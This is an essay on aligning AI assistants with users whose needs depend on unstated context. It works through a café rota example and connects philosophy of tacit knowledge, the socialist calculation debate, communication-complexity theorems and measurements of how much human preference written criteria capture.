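# Aligning AI assistants with people whose goals depend on tacit, unshared context

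## What an assistant cannot see about the person it works for

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out requests on someone's behalf, such as drafting a letter, repairing code or planning a month of shifts. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses the word in much the same way, for the people whose instructions the model should heed and for whom it should act. Aligning an assistant with its principal means getting it to produce results that are good for the principal, given their goals and situation. Whether a result is good often depends on something the principal never mentioned. Context here means the facts about a principal's situation that change which outcome is good for them, and unshared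 context is the part that the principal has and the assistant lacks.

Take a café manager who asks an assistant to cut next month's staffing cost by 10 percent. Her wage bill runs to £20,000 a month, so she wants to save £2,000. Her request is underspecified, which is to say that it leaves out information the assistant needs to carry it out as she wants. What bears on a good answer comes in five kinds:

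- What she said: 10 percent, staffing cost, next month.
- What she would say if asked. The lease requires the café to open by seven. She has known this for years, and it did not occur to her to type it.
- What sits in records that nobody gave the assistant, such as the till's hourly sales, the employment contracts and next month's holiday requests.
- What she recognises only on seeing a rota. Two of her staff make a bad Saturday shift together. She would not have put this on a list of requirements, but she winces when she sees the two names side by side.
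- What she has not yet decided. Closing on Mondays would save a good deal of money, and she keeps putting the question off.

Some of these facts are also goals, while others are constraints. A goal ranks options: of two rotas that are otherwise alike, the cheaper one is better, and the assistant may accept a slightly higher cost for slightly better service. A constraint rules options out. In symbols, the assistant chooses a rota *x* from a set *F* of permitted rotas to maximize its value *V(x)*; goals determine *V*, and constraints determine *F*. Askell and colleagues draw a similar line for Claude, which is to weigh most considerations against each other but never trade away a few "hard constraints". An unstated constraint is especially dangerous because constraints usually cost money to satisfy, so a search for savings tends to break them. Suppose two people work from seven to nine each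 morning at £15 an hour. Opening at nine instead saves 120 hours over a thirty-day month, or £1,800. That is nine tenths of the saving the manager asked for, but it breaches her lease. The Saturday pair belongs in *V*, since she might put up with them for one weekend when everybody else is away. The 10 percent could be either a constraint or a goal. If the owner has set a ceiling of £18,000, it is a constraint, and the assistant should look for the best rota under the ceiling; if she simply wants to spend less, it is a rough target for a goal.

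### Three accounts of tacit knowledge

People who write about this problem often use the term "tacit knowledge", meaning knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. The idea owes most to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His best-known statement of it, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from the opening of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that this could mean that we cannot tell everything we know at one time, or that we can never tell some of it.

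*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. Polanyi argues that in every act of knowing, we attend to one thing while relying on a set of clues. We can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot tell how, because we rely on its features without looking at them separately. Turning our attention to the clues can spoil the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers, for example, may find that he cannot play. A correct description of the clues does not replace the skill either. To stay upright, a cyclist who tilts by some angle must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by that angle, but nobody has learned to ride by studying this rule. Polanyi drew the sweeping conclusion that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even a driving manual is useful only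 to someone who can work out what its words refer to in the car.

Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) describes how investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a man named Gold, whom they suspected of being his accomplice. Fuchs hesitated over the photographs and recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about. Whether people recognise something depends on the form in which they see it. In the same way, the café manager will think of the Saturday problem when shown a filled-in rota, but not when shown a staff list.

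Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Further maxims about how to apply the earlier ones would raise the same problem, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true. People often miss that his claim is narrower than Polanyi's in one respect. Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that telling someone the reasons does not give them the skill. Later philosophers have disputed whether these are two types of knowledge, including Snowdon, whose address *Knowing How and Knowing That* borrows Ryle's title to reconsider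 his distinction. The chess example is still a fair warning to anyone who hopes to brief an assistant completely. The manager could write down "never put two new starters on together", and an assistant could apply it faithfully to a quiet Tuesday afternoon, when it would only cost her money.

The sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from telling others what they know. He names three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject.

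Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", either because someone is keeping a secret or because they do not realise what the other person needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge concerns the human body and brain, as in balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and its practices. Collins observes that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. He holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can at present foresee how to do so for collective knowledge.

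Collins also insists that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to whoever lacks them. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts how, in the 1970s, he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a laser of a new design, which American laboratories already had working. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had obtained something crucial through personal contact. Collins now says that a lot of this knowledge was relational, meaning that the builders could have told each other if they had known what to tell, although at the time it looked like knowledge that couldn't be put into words. An assistant is in the same position as those laboratories, because it can't tell from the outside whether a question would bring out what it is missing.

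In the laser story, one electrical lead had to be short, and builders who copied existing designs got a short one without knowing that it mattered. This fits neither description. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it can hardly be tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. The objection seems right, and such cases are common outside laboratories. A manager who adapts last month's rota every month may be keeping arrangements that work for reasons she has never noticed. If an assistant builds a rota from scratch, it discards those arrangements, and she cannot warn it about them.

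### Most of what is missing is merely unsaid

Set against these accounts, the five kinds of context look less mysterious than the word "tacit" suggests.

| Kind of context | What keeps it from the assistant | Is it tacit? |
|---|---|---|
| What she said | Nothing | No, though reading it as she meant it draws on collective tacit knowledge |
| What she would say if asked | Nobody asked | Only in Collins's relational sense |
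| What sits in records | The assistant has no access | At most in the relational sense; she may not know the figures herself |
| What she recognises on seeing a rota | She has no rota in front of her | Yes, in Polanyi's sense, and the skill behind it is Ryle's knowing how |
| What she has not decided | There is no answer yet | No, because there is nothing yet to know |

None of the five is somatic. A barista's feel for steaming milk matters to the coffee and hardly at all to the rota.

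The lease and the records are tacit only in the loose sense that nobody has mentioned them, not on the stricter definition. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that relational knowledge of this sort is tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. The manager's accountant, for example, may know the lease by heart. In software engineering, Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, similarly distinguishes implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and which people often have not consciously put into words. The lease is implicit, since a copy of it exists. Shaw also describes expectations that a client did not think to mention, and Askell and colleagues include such expectations in their account of helpfulness. Besides what a user asks for and the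 deeper goal behind it, they want Claude to attend to "background desiderata", standards that the user might not mention even when asked about that goal. Their example is a programmer who wants a bug fixed and would be annoyed to get the program back in a different language. He could easily say so in advance, but it would not occur to him that he needed to.

The Saturday pair is the harder case. It involves a fact about two employees and, separately, the manager's ability to spot the next bad combination, perhaps involving someone she hired last week. Once she has seen the draft rota and objected, she can state the fact as a rule, "not those two on a Saturday", and the assistant can keep it. The rule does not capture her ability, for Ryle's reason, and neither would a longer list of rules. That ability may also depend partly on where she is. Shaw describes a chemical plant where a new central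 control room gave less control than expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems from a smell or a change of sound as they walked around. They were as skilled as before, but those cues did not reach them in the control room. A manager who plans shifts from a spreadsheet at home may likewise know less than she does behind the counter, and an assistant that works from the spreadsheet cannot go to the counter to look.

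Whether the café should close on Mondays is a different case, because she has not yet decided. If the assistant asks, she may well answer, but she will form that answer in response to the question, from whatever considerations it brings to mind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made. Even if that is not true of every preference, it can be true of this one. An assistant that treats her preference as a missing fact will either guess it or press her to settle it, and either way it takes part in a decision that belongs to her.

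### What training on preferences supplies

Much of what an assistant brings to the manager's request was fixed before she typed it. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. In the method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people alternative answers to the same request, record which one each person picks, and fit a model to the choices so that it predicts what people prefer. That fitting is preference learning. Its product, the reward model, gives any answer a score, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. The usual assumption about the people, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, is that they choose noisily but sensibly: the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* E[*U(c)*]), where E[*U(c)*] is the value the person expects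 from it and *β* measures how reliably they pick the better option. When there are just two options, *A* and *B*, with known values, this becomes

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*U(A)* − *U(B)*])).

When *β* is 1, an answer that is better by one unit is chosen about 73 percent of the time, and one better by three units about 95 percent. When *β* is 0, both answers are equally likely to be chosen. The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate *U* from recorded choices.

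*U(c)* contains no term for the situation of the person choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that aligning a system with rewards of this kind treats preferences as static, complete and independent of context, when a person's preferences change over time and conflict from one context to another. A developer can add a description of the situation to what the model scores, but only if somebody has supplied one. Other training methods replace the human choices with written criteria. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that developers now improve models mainly through written principles, scoring guides and automatic checks. Their measurements indicate that such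 criteria miss part of what people prefer in every field they studied. Whichever method a developer uses, it produces a general tendency, which may well include the knowledge that cafés have leases but cannot include this café's opening hour.

Friedrich Hayek criticised economic planners for lacking the knowledge that people on the spot possess, and an assistant's developer is in a similar position. This raises two questions. The first is what anyone can learn about a person without access to that person's situation. The café manager's message, her reply to a question, her old rotas and the habits of a million other users all provide some information about her, and experiments can partly determine how much each provides. The second is when a centrally trained model misreads people systematically. A wrong guess about one café is a minor problem that its manager can correct. But if most cafés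 are free to open late, a model that has learned to suggest a later opening will give the same bad advice to every manager whose lease forbids it.

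## The socialist calculation debate and the cost of communicating preferences

The complaint that planners lack the knowledge that people on the spot have came out of the socialist calculation debate. From 1920 onwards, economists argued over whether a state that owned all the factories, mines and railways could decide sensibly how to use them. Most of that argument doesn't apply to software, but both sides had to work out what a distant decision-maker lacks and how much of it other people could supply. Developers of AI assistants have to answer the same two questions.

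### Why a planner needs prices for machines

The debate began when the Austrian economist Mises (1920) argued, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, that a socialist state could not calculate rationally at all. He accepted that consumer goods would still have exchange rates under socialism. If the state gave every citizen coupons for consumer goods, beer drinkers would swap their soft drinks for more beer, teetotallers would do the reverse, and soon everybody would know that one cigar trades for five cigarettes. Officials could learn from these rates what people wanted. Mises allowed that officials might even know exactly which goods people needed most.

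In his view they would still lack prices for the things used to make those goods, such as coal, steel and machines. The state owns all of these and never sells them, so nobody bids for them. His example is a new railway, which will make some transport cheaper but use up iron, coal, building materials and hours of work. Nobody can subtract tonnes of iron from hours of labour. With a money price for each, an accountant can compare the savings with the costs to see whether the line is worth building and which route is best. Without prices, officials can only make a vague estimate.

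He also named cases in which people can manage without such calculation. A farmer working alone can judge whether to extend his pasture or spend more time hunting, and a father can run a household in which he sees every process from beginning to end. A state enterprise in a market economy can still calculate, because the surrounding economy supplies prices. An assistant is in the same position as that enterprise because it can look up wage rates, rents and the price of milk, so it does not face the railway problem in its original form.

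Mises also admitted that someone calculating the cost of a waterworks cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except to the extent that fewer tourists would come. He didn't think this was a serious problem, because people can judge such things directly, without a price. But they can do this only for their own preferences. The café manager's assistant cannot directly judge how much she minds a bad Saturday, and a price list won't help it.

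### A planning board that adjusts prices

The best-known reply came from a Polish economist, Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*. He agreed that planners need prices but denied that they need a market to get them. Feiwel (1978), in *Price reform and inflation in Soviet-type economies*, sets out the distinction behind this. In everyday use, a price is the rate at which people exchange two goods on a market. In a wider sense it is "the terms on which alternatives are offered", and planners need nothing more than that. A passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces gives the procedure by which a Central Planning Board could find such prices:

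1. The board announces a price for every good. It could pick the first prices at random, though in practice it would begin from the existing ones.
2. Managers of publicly owned firms decide what to make and what to buy at these prices. Individuals decide what to consume and what work to do.
3. For each good, the board compares the quantity that people want with the quantity on offer.
4. It raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus.
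5. Everybody decides again at the new prices, and the board repeats the process until the quantities match.

Suppose that at a price of *p* pounds a litre, people want 120 − 40*p* million litres of milk and dairies supply 40 + 40*p* million. The board knows neither formula. It starts at £0.60, where people want 96 million litres and the dairies supply 64 million. It raises the price to £0.80, and the shortage falls from 32 million litres to 16 million. At £1, both quantities are 80 million litres. The board has found the right price without learning why anybody wants milk or how any dairy produces it.

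The managers keep their local knowledge, and the board collects only two totals for each good in each round, so this planner does not need to be all-knowing. An assistant does something similar when it shows someone a draft, is told it is "too long" and shortens it. But the board's procedure assumes that everyone already knows which goods need prices, and that conditions stay stable long enough for the prices to settle.

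### Knowledge that nobody has collected

By then Hayek had begun to move the argument from calculation to knowledge. In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) argued that the formal theory of economic equilibrium consists essentially of tautologies, because it works out what follows if people already know the relevant facts. To say anything about causes in the real world, economists must also explain how people come to know those facts and pass them on.

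In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that nobody has all the facts about people's preferences and the available resources. If one mind had them all, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. The facts exist as scattered and often contradictory fragments, and a large part of them is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One shipper makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. Somebody else knows that a machine is idle, or that a colleague has an unused skill. This dispersed knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change, so a planner who collected every fact would soon have to start again.

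Hayek thought prices dealt remarkably well with the problem of knowledge scattered among many people. If a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin disappears, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly. Hardly any of them know what happened, and they do not need to. Statistics are a poor substitute because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that planners must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". Earlier in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he mentions an alternative that readers tend to skip, which is for others to make the decision with that person's "active coöperation". An assistant may well have such cooperation from its user, though a planning ministry can hardly have it from every shipper.

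Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English version of a 1968 lecture, argues that competition is a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. If anybody knew in advance everything that economists treat as data, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to it. Beck, in a summary of the lecture also titled *Competition As A Discovery Procedure*, adds that on this view competition matters only when nobody can predict its results. For example, someone who opens a late-night noodle bar finds out whether residents want one. An official could not have learned this beforehand, however many residents he interviewed, because they had never considered it.

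Israel Kirzner, a later economist in the same tradition, called what such a person contributes "alertness" and distinguished it from search. Someone who looks up a telephone number knows what he is missing and can decide whether it is worth the trouble, but nobody can make that decision about a fact whose existence has never occurred to them. Kirzner's entrepreneur profits from an opportunity that was open to everyone but that only he noticed. Likewise, in the café example, an assistant can ask about opening hours only if something has prompted it to consider that a lease might fix them.

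### Three claims about missing knowledge

People who invoke this debate often conflate three explanations for why a planner lacks the knowledge he needs. First, people may be able to state the knowledge, but there may be too much of it, changing too fast, to send. Second, they may be unable to state it, as Polanyi's cyclist cannot say how he stays upright. Third, it may not exist until people act, as with the demand for late-night noodles. Better communication technology would help only with the first problem. Watching people work might reveal what they cannot state, but it would reveal nothing about a choice nobody has yet faced.

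Hayek's 1945 essay is known for its treatment of tacit knowledge, but it is mainly about the time and effort needed to send knowledge to a central planner. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), for instance, reads the argument as being about knowledge that is often tacit and hard to formulate as general rules. The essay's examples do not support this reading very well. A shipper can put "half empty, sails Thursday" in a telegram, but thousands of other people also have telegrams to send, and the ministry will not have read them all by Thursday. Hayek does write that such knowledge cannot enter statistics "by its nature", but his reason is that statisticians group unlike things together, not that the knowledge cannot be put into words. In Collins's terms, most of this knowledge is at best relational tacit knowledge.

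The claim that action creates knowledge comes from the 1968 lecture. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, distinguishes the use of knowledge already dispersed through society from the creation of new knowledge through innovation. The railway problem is different from both, because an official who knew everybody's wants perfectly would still have no common unit for comparing iron with labour.

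### Later replies from the planners

Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, recounts that Lange received a sharp criticism from Hayek in the summer of 1940, promised a reply by the autumn, and published one only in 1967. In 1945 Lange had also declined to revise his book on the subject because it was too far from what he by then believed. Kowalik thinks that Lange had moved towards a mixed economy with a full market mechanism. Lange's eventual reply was that an electronic computer could now solve the planners' equations directly. This answers the objection that officials cannot do the calculations in time, but it does not explain where they would get the numbers.

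The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell revived the case for planning in the 1990s. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes their proposal as detailed planning in physical units, with labour accounting and repeated balancing of inputs against outputs. Counting everything in hours of labour would give officials a common unit for the railway. Mises had already objected that hours of labour differ in quality, and that two articles may take the same labour but different amounts of raw material.

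The central tool is the input-output table, *A*, in which each column lists what goes into one unit of a good. If *x* is the list of total outputs and *d* is what consumers want, then

*x* = *Ax* + *d*, and so *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every quantity as it is. Suppose that a tonne of iron takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of iron for pit machinery. Consumers want 100 tonnes of iron and no coal. The foundries need coal, the mines need iron to dig it, that iron needs more coal, and so on. The equations settle at about 105.3 tonnes of iron and 52.6 tonnes of coal.

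Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found that ordinary computers could easily handle a table with 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. Under his scheme, a planner would recompute the plan every night from reports by factories and citizens. Managers would answer questions such as how much milk they need for one pound of cheese, then for two, then for three. Officials would sort citizens into consumption profiles. He grants that the objection that the planner would not know what to compute is "still very valid", but he replies that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter, electricity and health, and that a forecasting model can predict demand where those change slowly. This seems a fair reply about bread and electricity, but it helps much less with a request that depends on one café's lease and on two employees who work badly together.

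Simulations have not settled the matter either. Fernández Salguero analysed a program that places a planner and two kinds of market in the same artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. It scores them on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality and environmental damage. Over ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for one with stronger arbitrage and hedging. He does not take this to show that planning works better. The planner uses the table of inputs and the firms do not, about 41 percent of sectors in a representative economy have no firm at all, and the code always sets the planner's violations of rights to zero. The program also gives the planner a noisy reading of demand at no cost, and it includes innovation only as a penalty term, so nobody can invent anything. The test is therefore not evidence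 against the claims that knowledge is costly to send and that people create it by acting.

### Dividing many items between two people

Mathematicians and economists have since made the claim about how hard it is to communicate preferences exact by counting messages. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) starts with two people who each privately value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The object should go to whoever values it more. If both report their values, they use four bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They can always reach a right answer with two bits if the first person says only whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the second then decides. If she said "low", he gives her the object only when his own value is 0. If she said "high", he keeps it only when his value is 3. A well-designed exchange can therefore lead to the right decision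 without people reporting their preferences in full.

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that in general there is no such saving with many objects. They consider *L* different items to divide between two people, each of whom privately knows what every possible bundle is worth to them. A bundle may be worth more than its parts, like a left and a right shoe, or less, like two umbrellas. They showed that any procedure that always finds the most valuable division must also reveal supporting prices, at which each person would choose the share they get. With two people, this takes a price for each of the 2^*L* − 1 nonempty bundles (1,048,575 prices for 20 items), which is as many numbers as a complete description of one person's preferences.

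The theorem assumes that both people tell the truth and follow the agreed procedure, so the burden does not come from bargaining or bad faith. It also allows messages of any form. Segal presents this line of work as making Hayek's insight about prices precise. Hayek had observed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that used everyone's knowledge as well as prices do. The proof shows that any alternative that works must reveal prices, whether or not its designer thinks of them as prices.

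### The assistant as the other party

Suppose the café manager asks an assistant to build her a tool for planning rotas, with up to *L* optional features. Only she knows *v(S)*, what any set of features *S* would be worth to her, and only the assistant knows *c(S)*, what that set would cost to build. The best set maximises *v(S)* − *c(S)*.

For example, a holiday calendar and a wage calculator might each be worth £10 to her on its own, but £60 together, because the wage totals are right only if they account for who is on holiday. Building one costs £20, and building both costs £35. If the assistant asks her about each feature separately, it will find that each would lose £10 and build neither, even though building both would leave her £25 better off.

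It may not be obvious that this is a problem of dividing items between two people, since only the manager gets any features. The trick is to treat the assistant as keeping every feature that it does not build. Write *E* for the full set. If the manager gets *S*, the assistant saves *c(E)* − *c(S)* compared with building everything. The total value of this division is

*v(S)* + [*c(E)* − *c(S)*] = [*v(S)* − *c(S)*] + *c(E)*.

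Since *c(E)* does not depend on what they choose, the set that maximises the total also maximises *v(S)* − *c(S)*. The two problems are the same, so the theorem applies to the manager and her assistant without change. Nisan and Segal use the same construction in their proof.

With costs in place of a second person's values, the proof is short. Imagine two managers, Ann and Beth, who disagree about the worth of at least one set of features. Give each an assistant whose costs exactly equal her values, so that every set leaves her with a net benefit of zero. Suppose both conversations run word for word the same and end with the same set, *S*\*. Now swap the assistants. Each party speaks only from its own private knowledge and what it has heard so far, so the conversations run the same way again and end with *S*\* again. But Ann's values no longer match her assistant's costs. Because she and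 Beth disagree, there is some set *T* for which

*v*(Ann, *T*) − *v*(Beth, *T*) ≠ *v*(Ann, *S*\*) − *v*(Beth, *S*\*).

If the left side is larger, Ann would do better with *T* than with *S*\* when she has Beth's assistant. If it is smaller, Beth would do better with *T* than with *S*\* when she has Ann's. Either way, the procedure has given one of them the wrong answer. So each possible pattern of values needs its own conversation, which has to carry as much information as the whole pattern. If a manager could put a value on one set every five seconds, 20 features would take her about 1,456 hours, or 36 working weeks.

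Accepting a rougher answer does not help in the worst case. Nisan and Segal show that a procedure that guarantees more than half of the maximum total value must use at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items. For 20 items, that is 184,756 bits. In their hard cases, every bundle is worth either nothing or one unit. In the café example, there may be some set of features that is worth one unit to the manager and costs nothing, while every other choice leaves her no better off. With 20 features, a procedure that always finds such a set when one exists needs about 185,000 yes-or-no answers.

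### When twenty numbers are enough

If the value of a set is just the sum of the values of its features, the manager only needs to send one number for each feature, 20 in all, and the assistant adds them to get the value of any set. The figures below are minimums, except for the last column, which shows what she needs to send in this additive case.

| Optional features | Prices needed to find the best set every time | Yes-or-no answers needed to beat half the total value | Numbers needed when her values add up |
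|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,756 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 155,117,520 | 30 |

Only one side, her values or the costs, needs to be simple. If her values add up, she can give the assistant 20 numbers, even if the costs interact. If the costs add up, the assistant can list 20 prices and she can tick the features she wants, however complicated her preferences are. The million prices are necessary only when the features interact on both sides. But some natural kinds of simplicity do not help enough. Nisan and Segal show that when each extra item is worth less to a person the more they already have, finding an exact answer still takes a number of messages that grows exponentially with *L*.

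They conclude that enormous communication can be avoided only by knowing beforehand what class of preferences people have, or how likely each pattern is. Training on many people's choices can provide some of that knowledge. For example, a model may have learned that people who want a wage calculator nearly always want it to allow for holidays, so the manager doesn't need to mention them. The theorem concerns procedures that have to work for everybody, and few managers have preferences as complicated as those in the hard cases. But an assistant that asks fewer questions because of what it has learned relies on the manager resembling the people it learned from.

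### Checking an offer against a priced menu

People seldom describe all their preferences to a builder or a waiter. They look at the options and their prices, and choose. Segal shows that, for a large class of problems, the way to verify that an option is desirable while communicating the least information has this form. Each person gets a "budget set", a menu of alternatives, and checks that the proposed option is the best one on it for them.

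For the two-feature tool, the assistant would propose building both features for £35 and list the alternatives of either feature alone for £20 or neither for nothing. The manager says yes without telling the assistant that the pair is worth £60 to her, which she may not know herself. She needs only to see that none of the alternatives is a better deal. With 20 features, she says yes once instead of giving more than a million valuations. This also draws on her ability to recognise what suits her, as Fuchs recognised Gold on film.

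The manager can approve a set of features in a short message, but the menu of priced sets may be long. Nisan and Segal's lower bound applies to checking a choice as well as finding one, so in the worst case the assistant must still announce 1,048,575 prices, one for each combination of the 20 features. A computer can do this easily, but no manager will read them all. If the cost of a set is the sum of its features' costs, the assistant need only list 20 prices, because the manager can total any set herself. She still has to decide which set she wants, but Nisan and Segal do not count that effort because they measure only communication. If costs do not add up this way, the assistant has to shorten the menu, and her approval is then weaker evidence that she has chosen the best set. If it had offered the two features only separately, she would have turned both down, and neither she nor the assistant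 would have learned that the pair was worth having.

### How far an assistant resembles a planner

Like a central planner, an AI assistant's developer makes decisions for millions of people nobody at the company has met. Hayek's objection to statistics applies, because pooling training records means treating some cases as alike even when they differ in ways that matter to a particular café.

In other respects the assistant has a much easier job. A planning board has to make everybody's plans fit together, because iron that goes to the railway cannot go to the mines. One café's rota takes almost nothing away from another's, so the assistant can deal with each manager separately. A manager can also veto what the assistant proposes and explain why. A planning board that sees a surplus of milk learns only that the price is too high, while an assistant that is told "we have to open at seven, it's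 in the lease" learns the reason for the veto. Hayek allowed for this kind of active cooperation as an alternative to leaving the decision with the person who knows. The manager can also leave for a competitor, in which case the developer learns that something went wrong, but not that the problem was the opening hour.

The relationship between a user and an AI assistant lacks prices. A manager with a monthly subscription pays the same fee whether she asks for a rota or a poem, so the fee doesn't show her how much work an extra feature takes or show the assistant how much that feature is worth to her. Gogoll argues that software companies have a similar gap, because no mechanism like the price system gathers what their staff know about the ethical side of a product. One of his examples is a developer who knows that a cache keeps people's data for 72 hours after they delete it, but who sees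 this as a technical trade-off rather than a question of privacy. Everyone involved may be willing to speak and listen, yet the people making the decision still don't learn about it. His argument is theoretical, but it gives good reason to doubt that an assistant's willingness to help is enough. The assistant can fill some of the gap by saying how much work a request involves, for example that a feature would add two days. That would be a price in Lange's wider sense, even if no money changed hands.

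Of the arguments in the calculation debate, the claim that knowledge takes too much communication to convey applies best to AI assistants. Nisan and Segal's proof assumes nothing about markets or ownership, and it holds even for an assistant that wants only what is good for its user. Software may make much local knowledge easier to transfer, but 20 interacting features still have more than a million combinations. This rules out a complete briefing that would work for any possible user. An assistant can still produce a good rota if it starts with reasonable expectations and the manager corrects it where her preferences are unusual.

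The claim that knowledge does not exist until people act holds only in part. In Hayek's account, rival firms try things and customers decide which of them last. Nothing like that happens inside a conversation. If an assistant produces ten rotas and the manager rejects nine, she may well form new preferences, but she learns only what she thinks of the rotas. To learn whether her Monday customers would come on Tuesday instead, she would have to close on a Monday. The assistant can also be alert to things the manager has missed. With access to the till records, it might be the first to notice that almost nobody buys anything after four on Wednesdays.

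The debate did little to answer whether people can state what they know. An assistant is better placed than a planner to deal with this problem, because a manager who cannot say what makes a shift bad can still cross out names on the assistant's rota, as long as she sees it before the staff do.

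## How much of a preference can be put into words

Spangher and colleagues have measured how much of people's preferences about written work can be captured by stated criteria. They collected texts that people had already judged and searched for every criterion that might predict those judgments. They then trained a model directly on the texts and judgments to see how much better it predicted them than the criteria did. They call the difference the articulability gap.

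Spangher and colleagues' dataset holds 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. It is divided into 42 prediction tasks, such as which changes to a program its maintainers accepted, which papers won prizes and which jokes readers upvoted. The researchers took the judgments from existing records because newcomers to a field learn its standards in much the same way, by seeing what gets rewarded. The total makes the dataset look somewhat richer than it is, since about 219 million of the judgments are reactions to news organisations' tweets. Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes.

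### Programs, criteria and examples

For each task they built three predictors, each with access to everything the previous one had:

- A set of programs that run fixed checks. For a code change, one program checks whether any test that used to pass now fails.
- A worded model, which adds criteria written in ordinary language. A language model scores each text against them, for example on whether the note attached to a code change says what changed and why.
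- A full model, which learns from the texts and the judgments themselves, along with the scores on the criteria. For this they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open language model.

Some of the criteria came from four automatic methods that compare chosen texts with rejected ones to find possible differences between them. Others came from a bank of 53,413 criteria drawn from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

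They score each predictor by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one text that people chose and one that they did not. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the chosen text the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

articulated share = (AUC of the worded model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

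On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt, the worded model predicts upvotes with an AUC of 0.665 and the full model with an AUC of 0.792. Out of 1,000 pairs of stories, random guessing would pick the more popular one 500 times, the worded model 665 times and the full model 792 times. The criteria therefore account for 165 of the full model's 292 extra correct picks, or about 57 percent. The programs alone reach an AUC of 0.609, which accounts for 37 percent of the full model's gain over chance.

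The 43 percent is a share of what the full model can predict, not of everything readers like, and that model still gets 208 pairs in 1,000 wrong. Some of those errors must come from luck and from differences between readers, but some may reflect shared taste that the model failed to learn. Spangher and colleagues checked this for papers submitted to a machine learning conference by splitting each paper's reviewers into two random halves. The average recommendation of one half predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model, so the reviewers clearly knew a good deal that the model had not learned.

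### From press releases to short stories

The tasks below give one example from each field. The articulated share falls from 91 percent for press releases to 57 percent for stories.

| What the model predicts | Programs | Programs and worded criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether news outlets pick up a press release | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
| Whether a US agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
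| Upvotes for a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes for an answer to a mathematics question | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Whether maintainers accept a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| How often other papers cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Upvotes for a short story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

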